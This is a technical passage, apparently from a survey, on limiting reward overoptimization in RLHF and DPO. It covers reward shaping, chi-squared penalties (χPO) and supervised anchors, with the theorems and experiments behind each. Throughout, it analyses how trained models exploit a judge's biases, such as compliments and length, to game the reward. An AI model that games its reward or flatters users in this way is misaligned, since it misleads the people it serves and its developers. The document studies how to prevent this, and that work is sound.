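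Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B using PPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.005. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred answers produced after PPO to the supervised fine-tuned model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average response length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (supervised fine-tuned model) | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
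| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 71% | 1,207 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits move with the average score. If the average rises from 0 to 8, the upper limit rises too, and a response that exploits the judge more still gets a higher score.

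The experiment doesn't show that the original errors were heavy-tailed, or that the bound itself caused the improvement. PAR and the minimum–maximum method both compress the scores into a range of 1 without changing the penalty coefficient, which strengthens the penalty relative to the reward. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced exploitation. PAR mainly kept quality high for longer and had little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint, so part of its benefit resembles that of early stopping.

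A bounded reward can also misrepresent the true objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### DPO and judges that give marks or pick a winner

Fu and colleagues note that reward shaping doesn't apply to DPO, because DPO has no explicit reward. The catastrophic Goodhart theorem doesn't directly apply either, though this is an inference from the form of the loss, not a published result. If a judge overrates a response by a million points, the label records only that the response won. The loss for that pair starts at 0.69 and can't fall below zero, so even an enormous margin can't reduce it by more than 0.69. One pair therefore can't outweigh all the others the way one score of a million can dominate an average.

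Extreme responses are also unlikely to appear in DPO's data. If one response in a billion scores above 1,000, a dataset of 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference model will almost certainly contain none. If one does appear, the judge will choose it every time, which has the same effect on DPO as any other unanimous label.

An AI judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 also can't produce an infinite score. Moving 1% of responses from the lowest mark to the highest adds only 0.09 points to the average. But training can still exploit ordinary bias within that range. With marks that span 9 points and β_RL = 0.1, the earlier bound of 2M/β_RL allows up to 90 nats of KL divergence. If the judge adds one mark for a compliment that 20% of the reference model's responses contain, the optimal model at that β_RL includes it in 99.98% of responses.

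The result is similar when the reward is the chance of beating a fixed reference answer, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the reference answer contains no compliment and all responses are otherwise equal to it. Responses without a compliment then win 50% of the time. If responses with a compliment win 62% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a half-point bias, the optimal share of responses with a compliment is 46% at β = 0.1. If the judge has the same bias but always picks the response with the higher total score, the optimal share is 97%.

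## Chi-squared divergence in place of KL

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio between the trained model and the reference model, so very large ratios add little to the penalty. Huang and colleagues propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself. This restrains the model far more when it moves toward responses that the reference model almost never gives, but does little to limit a feature that is already common in the reference model's responses.

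### Averaging the density ratio

Write C for the average density ratio over the trained model's own responses:

C = average, over y drawn from π, of π(y)/π_ref(y).

C is 1 when the two models are identical and larger otherwise. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = C − 1.

Huang and colleagues halve this value, so a coefficient of β subtracts (β/2)·χ² from the reward. For small drifts, half the chi-squared divergence nearly equals the KL divergence, but the difference increases as the ratios grow. If a feature appears in a share p of the reference model's responses and in all of the trained model's, the KL divergence is log(1/p), while C is 1/p.

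| Share under the reference model | KL divergence to reach 100% (nats) | C at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

In the power-law example, where the average score rose by 15 points with almost no KL divergence, C rises from about 10⁵ to 10⁸ as the KL divergence falls. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty is already about 5,000 points at the lowest threshold.

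No other policy can gain those 15 points with a small chi-squared divergence either, because the gain in average score is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores on the reference model's responses. In this example the standard deviation is 0.87, so a gain of 15 points needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. This limit holds only if the variance is finite. If the tail were t^(−1.5), the same construction would have a chi-squared divergence of about 100/√t, which falls to zero as the threshold rises, so chi-squared would fail in the same way as KL.

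### How far a reward model's error can grow

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on responses that the reference model wrote. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on such responses. The trained model writes different responses, and its average error there satisfies

average size of the error under π ≤ √C·ε.

Averaging over the trained model's responses is the same as averaging over the reference model's responses with each one weighted by its density ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of ratio × error to the root-mean-square ratio times the root-mean-square error. The average squared ratio over the reference model's responses is C. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this bound for the gap in reward between a new response and one from the reference model, because pairwise labels determine only reward gaps.

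C therefore measures coverage. If C is 4, the average error is at most twice ε. KL divergence gives no such limit. Suppose a reward model is exact except on one response in a million, which it overrates by 100 points, so that ε is 0.1. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has an average error of 1 point, ten times ε, but its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Its C is about 101, so the formula limits the average error to 1.005 points. The policy that doubled the share of compliments from 20% to 40% has a slightly higher KL divergence, 0.11 nats, but its C is only 1.26, so its average error can exceed ε by at most 12%.

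A similar argument shows that the error in the estimated improvement over the reference model is at most ε·√χ². Subtracting the penalty leaves

ε·√χ² − (β/2)·χ² ≤ ε²/(2β).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how far the policy drifts. With ε = β = 0.1, a policy can gain at most 0.05 points of penalized reward from the reward model's errors. In the one-in-a-million example, the policy gains 1 point from the error and loses about 5 to the chi-squared penalty. A KL penalty with the same β would subtract 0.008 points.

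Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, call this principle *pessimism*. A pessimistic method ranks policies by a cautious estimate of their reward, which it lowers most where data are scarce.

### The χPO loss

DPO relies on the earlier formula, in which a response's reward is β·log z plus a constant for the prompt, where z is the response's density ratio. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the reward is instead β·z plus a constant for the prompt, but only for responses to which the optimal policy assigns nonzero probability.

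In the compliment example at β = 0.1, the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty always gives a compliment, and the density ratio of every other response is exactly zero. The best policy would be the same if the judge's bonus were 5 points instead of half a point, so the size of the bonus can't be inferred from the ratios.

Huang and colleagues solve this by keeping a KL term, so the total penalty is β·(χ²/2 + KL). As a response's probability approaches zero, log z goes to minus infinity, which keeps every probability above zero. The reward is then β·(z + log z) plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO:

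χPO loss = −log σ(β·[φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)]), where φ(z) = z + log z.

Here z_w and z_l are the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The only other change from DPO is that the loss clips the number inside σ to between −2R and 2R if rewards lie between 0 and R. The KL term can have a much smaller weight than the chi-squared term without weakening the theoretical guarantee, as long as the weight is positive.

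The new formula also limits the density ratio z at the optimum. The ratios average 1 over the reference model's responses, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. No reward exceeds that response's reward by more than R, so z + log z is at most 1 + R/β for every response. Any z above 1 is therefore less than 1 + R/β. The same argument with log z alone gives a bound of exp(R/β).

| R/β | Largest ratio with KL alone | Largest ratio with chi-squared and KL |
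| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 20 | 485 million | 21 |

### What the guarantee promises

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Take any such policy for comparison and let C* be its average density ratio. Let n be the number of labeled pairs and N the number of policies that the network could represent, which they treat as finite for simplicity. With the best β, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the comparison policy's average reward exceeds that of χPO's policy by at most a constant times

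V·e^(2R)·√(C*·log(N/δ)/n).

The proof assumes that:

- the reference model wrote both responses in each pair;
- the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R;
- the network can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty;
- for every policy the network can represent, β·φ(z) differs by at most V between any two responses to the same prompt.

Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the limit. For the same limit, a comparison policy with a C* of 5 needs five times as many pairs as one with a C* of 1. The weaker guarantee for DPO depends on the largest C among all candidate policies.

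For a fixed β, the limit also contains a term proportional to β·C* and another proportional to 1/(β·n). A stronger penalty increases the first term and decreases the second. The best β depends on C*, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for all comparison policies at once, but the limit then grows with C* instead of √C*.

The formula is more useful for showing how the limit changes than for calculating it. The factor e^(2R) rises from 7.4 at R = 1 to 22,026 at R = 5. It appears because a pair whose rewards are far apart nearly always gets the same label, so the labels give little information about the size of the gap.

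The assumption about V is important in practice because the χPO loss, like DPO's, compares only labeled responses. It therefore doesn't rule out the policy in the earlier three-response example that put 99% of its probability on the unlabeled response. At β = 0.1, a network that can represent that policy needs a V of at least 5.8, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. The clip doesn't exclude such policies either, because it acts only on labeled pairs.

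Huang and colleagues also analyze a version with a separate reward model, called χ²-RLHF, whose guarantee doesn't involve V. It samples responses from the current policy and subtracts β·π/(π_ref + η·π) from each reward, where η is a small smoothing constant. The penalty on a single response can't exceed β/η. Even at the largest η the theorem allows, this maximum is 8R, eight times the largest possible reward.

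The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form, including circular ones, no algorithm can offer a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. More labels don't help, because the missing comparisons involve responses outside the data. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee for such preferences, but under a stronger coverage condition. Later theoretical work has built on χPO. For example, *SquareχPO* (2025) adds robustness and differential privacy, which formally limits what the trained model reveals about any one training example.

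### Four responses and a wrong reward estimate

Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with one prompt and four possible responses. The reference model gives a decent response 50% of the time, a poor one 40%, an excellent one 5%, and a bad one 5%. If the developer has ten labeled pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither the excellent response nor the bad one appears in any of them.

The developer knows that one of the two rare responses is worth 1 point and the other 0, but neither is labeled, so both possibilities fit the data equally well. Suppose the reward estimate reverses the two values. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies for this estimate are as follows.

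| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

With DPO, the probability of the decent response falls from 50% to 6%, even though the labels tend to favor it over the poor one. The lost probability goes to a response that appeared in no comparisons. χPO makes the same mistake about the bad response, but its limit on the density ratio leaves most of the probability on the decent one.

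Part of this difference comes from using the same β for both methods. In this example, DPO's average true reward is highest at a β of about 0.55, where it reaches 0.34, while χPO's is highest near 0.14, where it reaches 0.37. At β = 0.05, χPO also falls below the reference model, to 0.28. Huang and colleagues construct a related case with a second prompt, where the best response is only slightly better than the others. With a β large enough to contain the error on the first prompt, DPO learns too little on the second, so no single β works well for it. Adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't fix this case.

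The example also assumes that the estimate happens to rank the two rare responses in the wrong order. If it ranked them correctly, DPO would score 0.97 and χPO only 0.62. Averaged over the two possibilities, DPO scores 0.50 and χPO 0.49. Pessimism therefore protects against a bad outcome here without improving the average. It should help more with a real reward model, because optimization favors the highest scores among a huge number of responses, and many of those scores will be overestimates.

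### Tests on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, starting from a supervised fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
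| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally at the usual DPO setting of one pass with β = 0.05. χPO does better when training is too long or regularization is too weak. In a longer run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then deteriorated, while χPO kept improving before leveling off. But χPO still overoptimizes to some extent, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by about 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

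The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty. At equal β, χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the full KL penalty, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference model. DPO with a larger β would also have stayed closer, but the comparison doesn't include one. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, though these win rates cover only a tenfold range. They call the evaluation preliminary, and it used a 1-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

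### Chi-squared penalties in online reinforcement learning

Online training can use a chi-squared penalty directly. Huang and colleagues ask how to learn from limited data, while *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) arrives at the penalty by assuming that the reward itself is misspecified. It requires only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference model's behavior. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves gold reward below the reference model's.

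They prove a lower limit on the gain in gold reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations over the reference model's responses,

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The square root comes from the part of the judge's score that gold reward doesn't explain. That part has a variance of 1 − ρ², so a policy can raise the part's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). Any further rise in the judge's score must come from higher gold reward.

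The guaranteed gold gain is small when the correlation is weak. At χ² = 1, it is at most 0.5 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.8, and 0.21 for a correlation of 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy could improve both rewards, but no policy has a lower limit on its gold gain above zero. Training to maximize that limit would then leave the model unchanged. Their formula for the penalty's strength requires the correlation ρ, so the developer needs gold scores for a sample of the reference model's responses.

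Let r be the judge's score for a response, and let m be the reference model's average score on the prompt. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, if β is at least m minus the lowest score, the optimal density ratio is 1 + (r − m)/β. The average of any feature, including gold reward, then shifts by exactly its covariance with the judge's score, divided by β. Under a KL penalty, this holds only approximately, for small drifts.

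If gold reward correlates positively with the score, it therefore can't decrease within this range, so there is no hump. But the range may be narrow. If the lowest score is 3 standard deviations below average, χ² can be at most 1/9, and a gold reward with a correlation of 0.4 rises by at most 0.13 standard deviations. With a smaller β, some ratios reach zero and the rule no longer holds.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in an RLHF task, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. The figures are medians over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

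| Training | Gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

With either penalty, the policy avoids the collapse and improves on the reference model. The difference between the two penalties is 0.13, about half of the KL runs' standard deviation across seeds. Chi-squared's clearer advantage is that its results varied less. The larger reward model is also an imperfect standard, since the researchers found that a policy could exploit it under enough optimization.

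Laidlaw and colleagues also tested KL and chi-squared penalties in a traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation, a simulated insulin pump and a small grid world. When the penalties compared individual choices, as in RLHF, chi-squared had the higher median only in the traffic simulation. When the penalties compared the situations a policy reached together with its choices in them, chi-squared did better in all four. The two methods of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response to a prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where a small change in one choice can lead to very different situations.

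### A bias present throughout the labels

Huang and colleagues' guarantee concerns errors caused by sparse data. In it, the true reward is whatever reward generated the labels. If the judge adds half a point for a compliment in every comparison, that half point is part of the "true" reward, and χPO learns it.

Compliments are also well covered. A policy that gives one every time has a C of only 5, so it is among the policies that χPO is guaranteed to match. The table shows the optimal share of compliments under three penalties, with the same half-point bonus and a starting share of 20%.

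| β | KL alone | Chi-squared alone | Both, as in χPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 28% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 36% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 60% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 100% | 98% |

At β = 0.1, chi-squared alone allows more flattery than KL alone. The combined penalty allows less at every β, but mostly because it adds the two penalties together. Halving its β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises flattery to about the level KL alone allows at 0.1.

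More data can make the bias worse. Under the theory, β should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, because a reward model trained on more labels makes smaller errors. If a developer starts at β = 0.5 and collects 100 times as many labels, β falls to 0.05. The optimal share of compliments then rises from 29% to 98%, although the judge hasn't changed.

Laidlaw and colleagues' result accounts for systematic bias, because the bias lowers the correlation between proxy and gold reward. But a developer who estimates that correlation from the biased judge's own labels will overestimate it and choose a penalty that is too weak. The guarantee also covers only average gold reward, so flattery can still increase if other improvements offset the harm.

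Chi-squared also penalizes reinforcing a rare skill more than reinforcing a common bias. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge correctly scores a solution 1 point higher than a failure. At β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy solve the problem 96% of the time. Under χPO's penalty, solutions become at most 11 times as likely, so the rate stays below 1.1%. This limit makes sense if the judge was trained on too few solutions to identify one, but not if the judge is reliable.

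The developer could lower β until the model learns the solution. With χPO's penalty, the model can reach a 99% success rate at β = 0.001, but at that β a bonus of 0.01 points raises compliments on other prompts from 20% to 98%. With a KL penalty, it can reach 99% at a β of about 0.087, where the same bonus raises compliments only to 22%. Replacing KL with chi-squared therefore suits a developer who worries about strange responses outside the data, but it can make the trade-off worse if the judge's main fault is a bias toward something common and the useful behavior is rare.

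## Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO

Instead of changing the divergence, a developer can add a second loss that raises the likelihood of selected responses during preference training. This *SFT anchor* is the same loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. With y_a for a response the model should imitate and γ for the weight of the new term, the combined loss is

loss = −log σ(β·Δ) − γ·log π(y_a).

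Usually y_a is the chosen response, y_w.

Developers began adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO before there was much theory behind it. Yan and colleagues credit two 2024 papers on the ChatGLM models with showing that the added loss makes DPO more stable, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it a common practice. Iterative reasoning preference optimization, which repeatedly trains a model on its own reasoning, also includes the term, and Llama 3's developers reported a coefficient of 0.2. Such a coefficient means little unless the reader knows whether the code sums or averages log probabilities over tokens. For a 300-token response, a weight of 0.2 on the average equals a weight of about 0.0007 on the sum.

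### Why a chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin Δ, so it can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops more. *DPO-Shift* (2025) calls this likelihood displacement, finds it on both training and test data, and links it to pairs with similar responses.

A single pair shows how similarity matters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities, and s for σ(−β·Δ), the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. With y_w as the anchor, a small training step changes log π(y_w) in proportion to

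β·s·(|g_w|² − g_w·g_l) + γ·|g_w|².

The product g_w·g_l is large when a change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely, as happens when they share wording. If the product exceeds |g_w|², DPO alone makes the chosen response less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves for this one-pair case that the γ term can only raise the chosen response's likelihood.

With the anchor, the chosen response loses probability only if

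g_w·g_l / |g_w|² > 1 + γ/(β·s).

At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.2 at the start of training, when s is 0.5, and rises to 3 once s has fallen to 0.05. The anchor therefore has little effect at first and comes to dominate as the model learns to rank the pair.

Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradients with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Under DPO, the rejected response's gradient is π(y_w)/π(y_l) times the chosen response's and comes to dominate, while the chosen response's gradient vanishes. With the supervised loss added, the size of the chosen response's gradient approaches γ/π(y_w) instead, so training can keep raising that response's probability.

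The imbalance is partly due to the choice of units. The two DPO gradients have the same size, β·s, with respect to log probabilities, and Yan and colleagues also find gradients of similar scale for single tokens. But in either unit, DPO's gradient on the chosen response shrinks while the anchor's remains.

Likelihood can fall without the model getting worse. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-13B with plain DPO on mathematics problems. The responses came either from the larger Baichuan2-33B, whose outputs resemble the 13B model's, or from outside sources. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers. Before DPO, the model earned full marks on 32.2% of its answers.

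| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Change in chosen log probability per token | Change in rejected log probability per token | Full marks after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 37.1% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 28.3% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 26.8% |

The chosen responses became less likely only in the most successful run. The rows use data from different sources, so the table doesn't show that this drop helped. But a developer can't judge an anchor by whether it keeps the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling, because some of the probability may have moved to better answers.

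Yan and colleagues didn't test DPO with the supervised term on a language model, but their version of SLiC includes the same term, with a weight of 0.1. On one set of mathematics problems, the 33-billion-parameter model got full marks on 29.3% of answers when trained with SLiC, compared with 29.9% when trained with DPO.

### From the least favorable reward to a supervised loss

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derives the anchor from pessimism, the principle behind χPO. Many rewards are consistent with the labels, especially for responses that nobody compared. The method therefore evaluates each policy with a reward that fits the labels reasonably well but is unfavorable to that policy.

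1. Let L(r) be the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function r on the labels. Choose a baseline, which is a set of responses that the data cover well, such as the chosen ones.
2. Give each policy π the score

   min over r of { η·[average r over π − average r over the baseline − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }.

The minimization favors a reward that gives π a low score relative to the baseline, but a reward that contradicts the labels has a high L(r), and η sets how much misfit is acceptable. Choosing the policy with the highest score is then a *maximin* problem, a maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards. Exchanging the order puts the maximum over policies inside the minimum over rewards. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_opt, and its penalized reward is β·log Z. For a baseline response y, the bracketed expression is therefore β·log Z − r(y), which equals −β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) by the rearranged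 formula for r(y). The reference model's part is constant, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

The result is

DPO loss − η·β·(average of log π(y) over the baseline).

The objective adds to the DPO loss a supervised fine-tuning loss with weight γ = η·β, which trains the model to imitate the baseline. This imitation has the same effect as assuming low rewards for responses about which the labels provide little information.

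Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The reference model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the training data has one comparison, in which *a* is preferred to *b*. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever *b* has zero probability, however the rest is split between *a* and *c*. An even split averages 0.5 points, less than the reference model's 0.675. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on *a*, with any positive weight, makes the optimal model always give *a*.

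This remedy relies on the label being right. Suppose the judge wrongly preferred *a*, perhaps because it contained a compliment, when *b* was worth 1 point and *a* only 0.5. The anchored model would still always give *a* and earn 0.5 points, again less than the reference model.

### The guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that their maximin policy competes with any policy that the data cover. Let n be the number of labeled pairs, let all rewards lie between 0 and R, and let M count the reward functions under consideration, treating nearly identical ones as the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the comparison policy's average reward exceeds that of the maximin policy by at most

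[0.61·(1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·√(log(M/δ)) + KL]/√n.

Here KL is the comparison policy's divergence from the reference model. A reward function has an average error on the comparison policy's responses, measured against the baseline, and a root-mean-square error on the labeled pairs. C is the largest possible ratio of the first error to the second. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward must be among the reward functions considered.

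As with χPO, quadrupling the data halves the limit. The formula also includes a factor that grows exponentially with R, so it is a poor guide to how many labels a real project needs.

The theorem sets β to 1/√n and makes η proportional to 1/√n, so the anchor's weight η·β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A developer who followed this rule and collected 100 times as many labels would divide β by 10 and the anchor's weight by 100. Weakening the anchor this way makes sense for random errors, which average out as labels accumulate. But a judge's consistent preference for compliments doesn't average out, so the anchor would do less and less to limit its effect.

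### Tests on two chat models

Liu and colleagues applied the method to two models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained the Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma-based model on a smaller mixture of public data. They used the chosen response as the anchor, set η to 0.005, and kept the other settings the same as for DPO. GPT-4 judged all the results in the table.

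| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with anchor | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score, from 1 to 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

In direct comparisons, the anchored models beat the DPO models 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 examples, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither is clearly different from 50%. The anchored models did better on every measure, which makes a small benefit plausible.

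During training, the chosen responses' log probabilities stayed notably higher with the anchor. If the code follows the formula, the anchor's weight at β = 0.1 would be 0.0005. By the earlier condition, an anchor this weak has almost no effect on a pair until the model ranks the pair with over 99% confidence. The difference in likelihood may therefore come mainly from pairs on which DPO would otherwise keep suppressing the rejected response.

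Liu and colleagues argue that β changes only the size of DPO's gradient, while the anchor also changes its direction. This is true for one pair at one point in training, but over a whole dataset β also sets the target margin and, because s depends on β·Δ, changes the relative weight of different pairs. The anchor also encourages the model to keep probability on particular responses, which no value of β can do.

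### The convexity objection

Huang and colleagues accept the guarantee for the maximin policy but object to exchanging the order of the minimum and the maximum. The exchange is valid if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its rewards. (Liu and colleagues state a somewhat weaker condition.) Rewards that are linear in fixed features form a convex set, but those that a neural network can represent generally don't, since the average of two networks' outputs may need a larger network.

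The four-response example from the discussion of χPO shows why averages matter. In that example, the labels don't show which of two equally rare responses is excellent and which is bad. Suppose the network can represent only two reward functions, one for each possibility. At β = 0.1, one leads to a policy that gives the excellent response 94% of the time, and the other leads to a policy that gives the bad response 94% of the time.

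A supervised loss on reference-model samples doesn't favor either of these policies, because the two rare responses are equally common in the samples. The average supervised loss is 5.08 for both policies, so the choice between them is arbitrary at any γ. Computing the loss on the chosen responses instead doesn't help, since neither rare response is among them.

Suppose the network could also represent the average of the two rewards, which gives each rare response half a point. The resulting policy's supervised loss is 2.51, so even a tiny anchor would select it. It gives the decent response 83% of the time and each rare one 8%, for an average true reward of 0.50. The other two policies average 0.97 or 0.03, depending on luck.

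Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a proof by adding a second prompt. For any number of pairs n, they construct a case where the anchored model has at least a 6% chance of doing worse than a model that always gives the decent response. If β is at most 1/(2·log n), which is 0.045 for 60,000 pairs, the shortfall is at least 1/16 of a point. With a larger β, it is at least a constant divided by log n, so squaring the number of pairs only halves this lower limit. This holds for every anchor weight. In the same case, χPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

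The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often the anchor fails in practice. It uses a network that can represent only two rewards. A real language model can represent many rewards in between, but nobody has shown that this restores the guarantee. For now, the case for the anchor is mostly empirical, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues can't settle the question because a small average gain is compatible with serious errors on rare responses.

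### Which responses to imitate

The anchor's effect on a judge's bias depends on the responses it contains. The theory requires only that the data cover the baseline well, and Liu and colleagues mention the chosen responses and the initial model's responses as options. Another option is to use independent demonstrations, such as answers written by trusted people.

In the running example, 20% of responses contain a compliment before training. If the pairs are random samples from the reference model, 24% of the chosen responses contain one. Suppose 2% of the independent demonstrations do. At β = 0.1, DPO alone raises the share of responses with a compliment to 97%. The table shows the optimum with each anchor, where γ multiplies the summed log probability.

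| Anchor | Compliments in the anchor data | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen responses | 24% | 96% | 52% | 26% |
| Samples from the reference model | 20% | 96% | 49% | 22% |
| Independent demonstrations | 2% | 95% | 35% | 5% |

Anchoring to chosen responses copies what the judge favored, but only the effect of choosing between two samples. DPO amplifies the same preference much further, so even this anchor can reduce flattery, though it can't bring the share of responses with a compliment below 24%. With an AI judge that always picks the flattering response from an otherwise equal pair, 36% of the chosen responses contain a compliment. At γ = 0.2, the optimum is then 44%, compared with 28% for an anchor of reference-model samples.

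The judge's choices do not affect samples from the reference model. The supervised loss on these samples equals the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), plus a constant. This loss therefore also preserves the reference model's faults, including its original 20% rate of compliments.

Of the three, only independent demonstrations can add information about quality. If they rarely contain flattery but often include a needed drug warning, the fine-tuning loss reduces flattery and increases warnings, which no value of β can do when the judge rewards both equally. Answers that a developer selected with the same judge, or took from a model trained on that judge's scores, are not independent and may contain the same bias.

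Demonstrations can also differ from anything the model would write. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, using dataset solutions as the chosen responses gave worse results than using Baichuan2's own answers. The experiment tested DPO pairs rather than a separate supervised term, but it is a reason to check how outside text affects quality before giving it a large weight. A strong anchor of any kind also limits how much the model can learn from the judge's correct preferences, and at a large enough γ the training is little more than supervised fine-tuning.

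### Length with and without the anchor

A judge's labels alone can pass on its preference for longer answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO training on labels from GPT-4o with training on labels based only on the size of the model that wrote each response, and reports that GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer. A supervised fine-tuning loss on the responses GPT-4o chose would pass on some of the same preference.

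Even so, adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses may shorten DPO's answers. In experiments by Park and colleagues, DPO roughly doubled the length of answers, although the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. A model that only imitated the chosen responses would have stayed near their average length.

The anchor does not address another possible cause of long answers. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO favors length partly because its loss sums log density ratios over tokens. A chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one can get an inflated implicit reward and contribute more to the gradient. Their remedy, SamPO, changes the DPO loss itself to compare equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two responses.

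The anchor may even lengthen answers. For Liu and colleagues' Mistral model, the anchor's gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.7 percentage points without the length correction and 2.1 with it. This could mean that the anchored model wrote longer answers than the DPO model, but the paper's main results don't include response lengths.

None of the studies described here measures flattery or formatting with and without the anchor, or compares the three kinds of anchor data with everything else held fixed. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) comes closest to testing a separate anchor, because it adds a "gold" response to each training pair. It reports relatively short answers and, in one setting, the best benchmark performance. But its loss also differs from DPO's in other ways, so the gold response may not be the reason for these results.

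## Penalties aimed at the judge's errors

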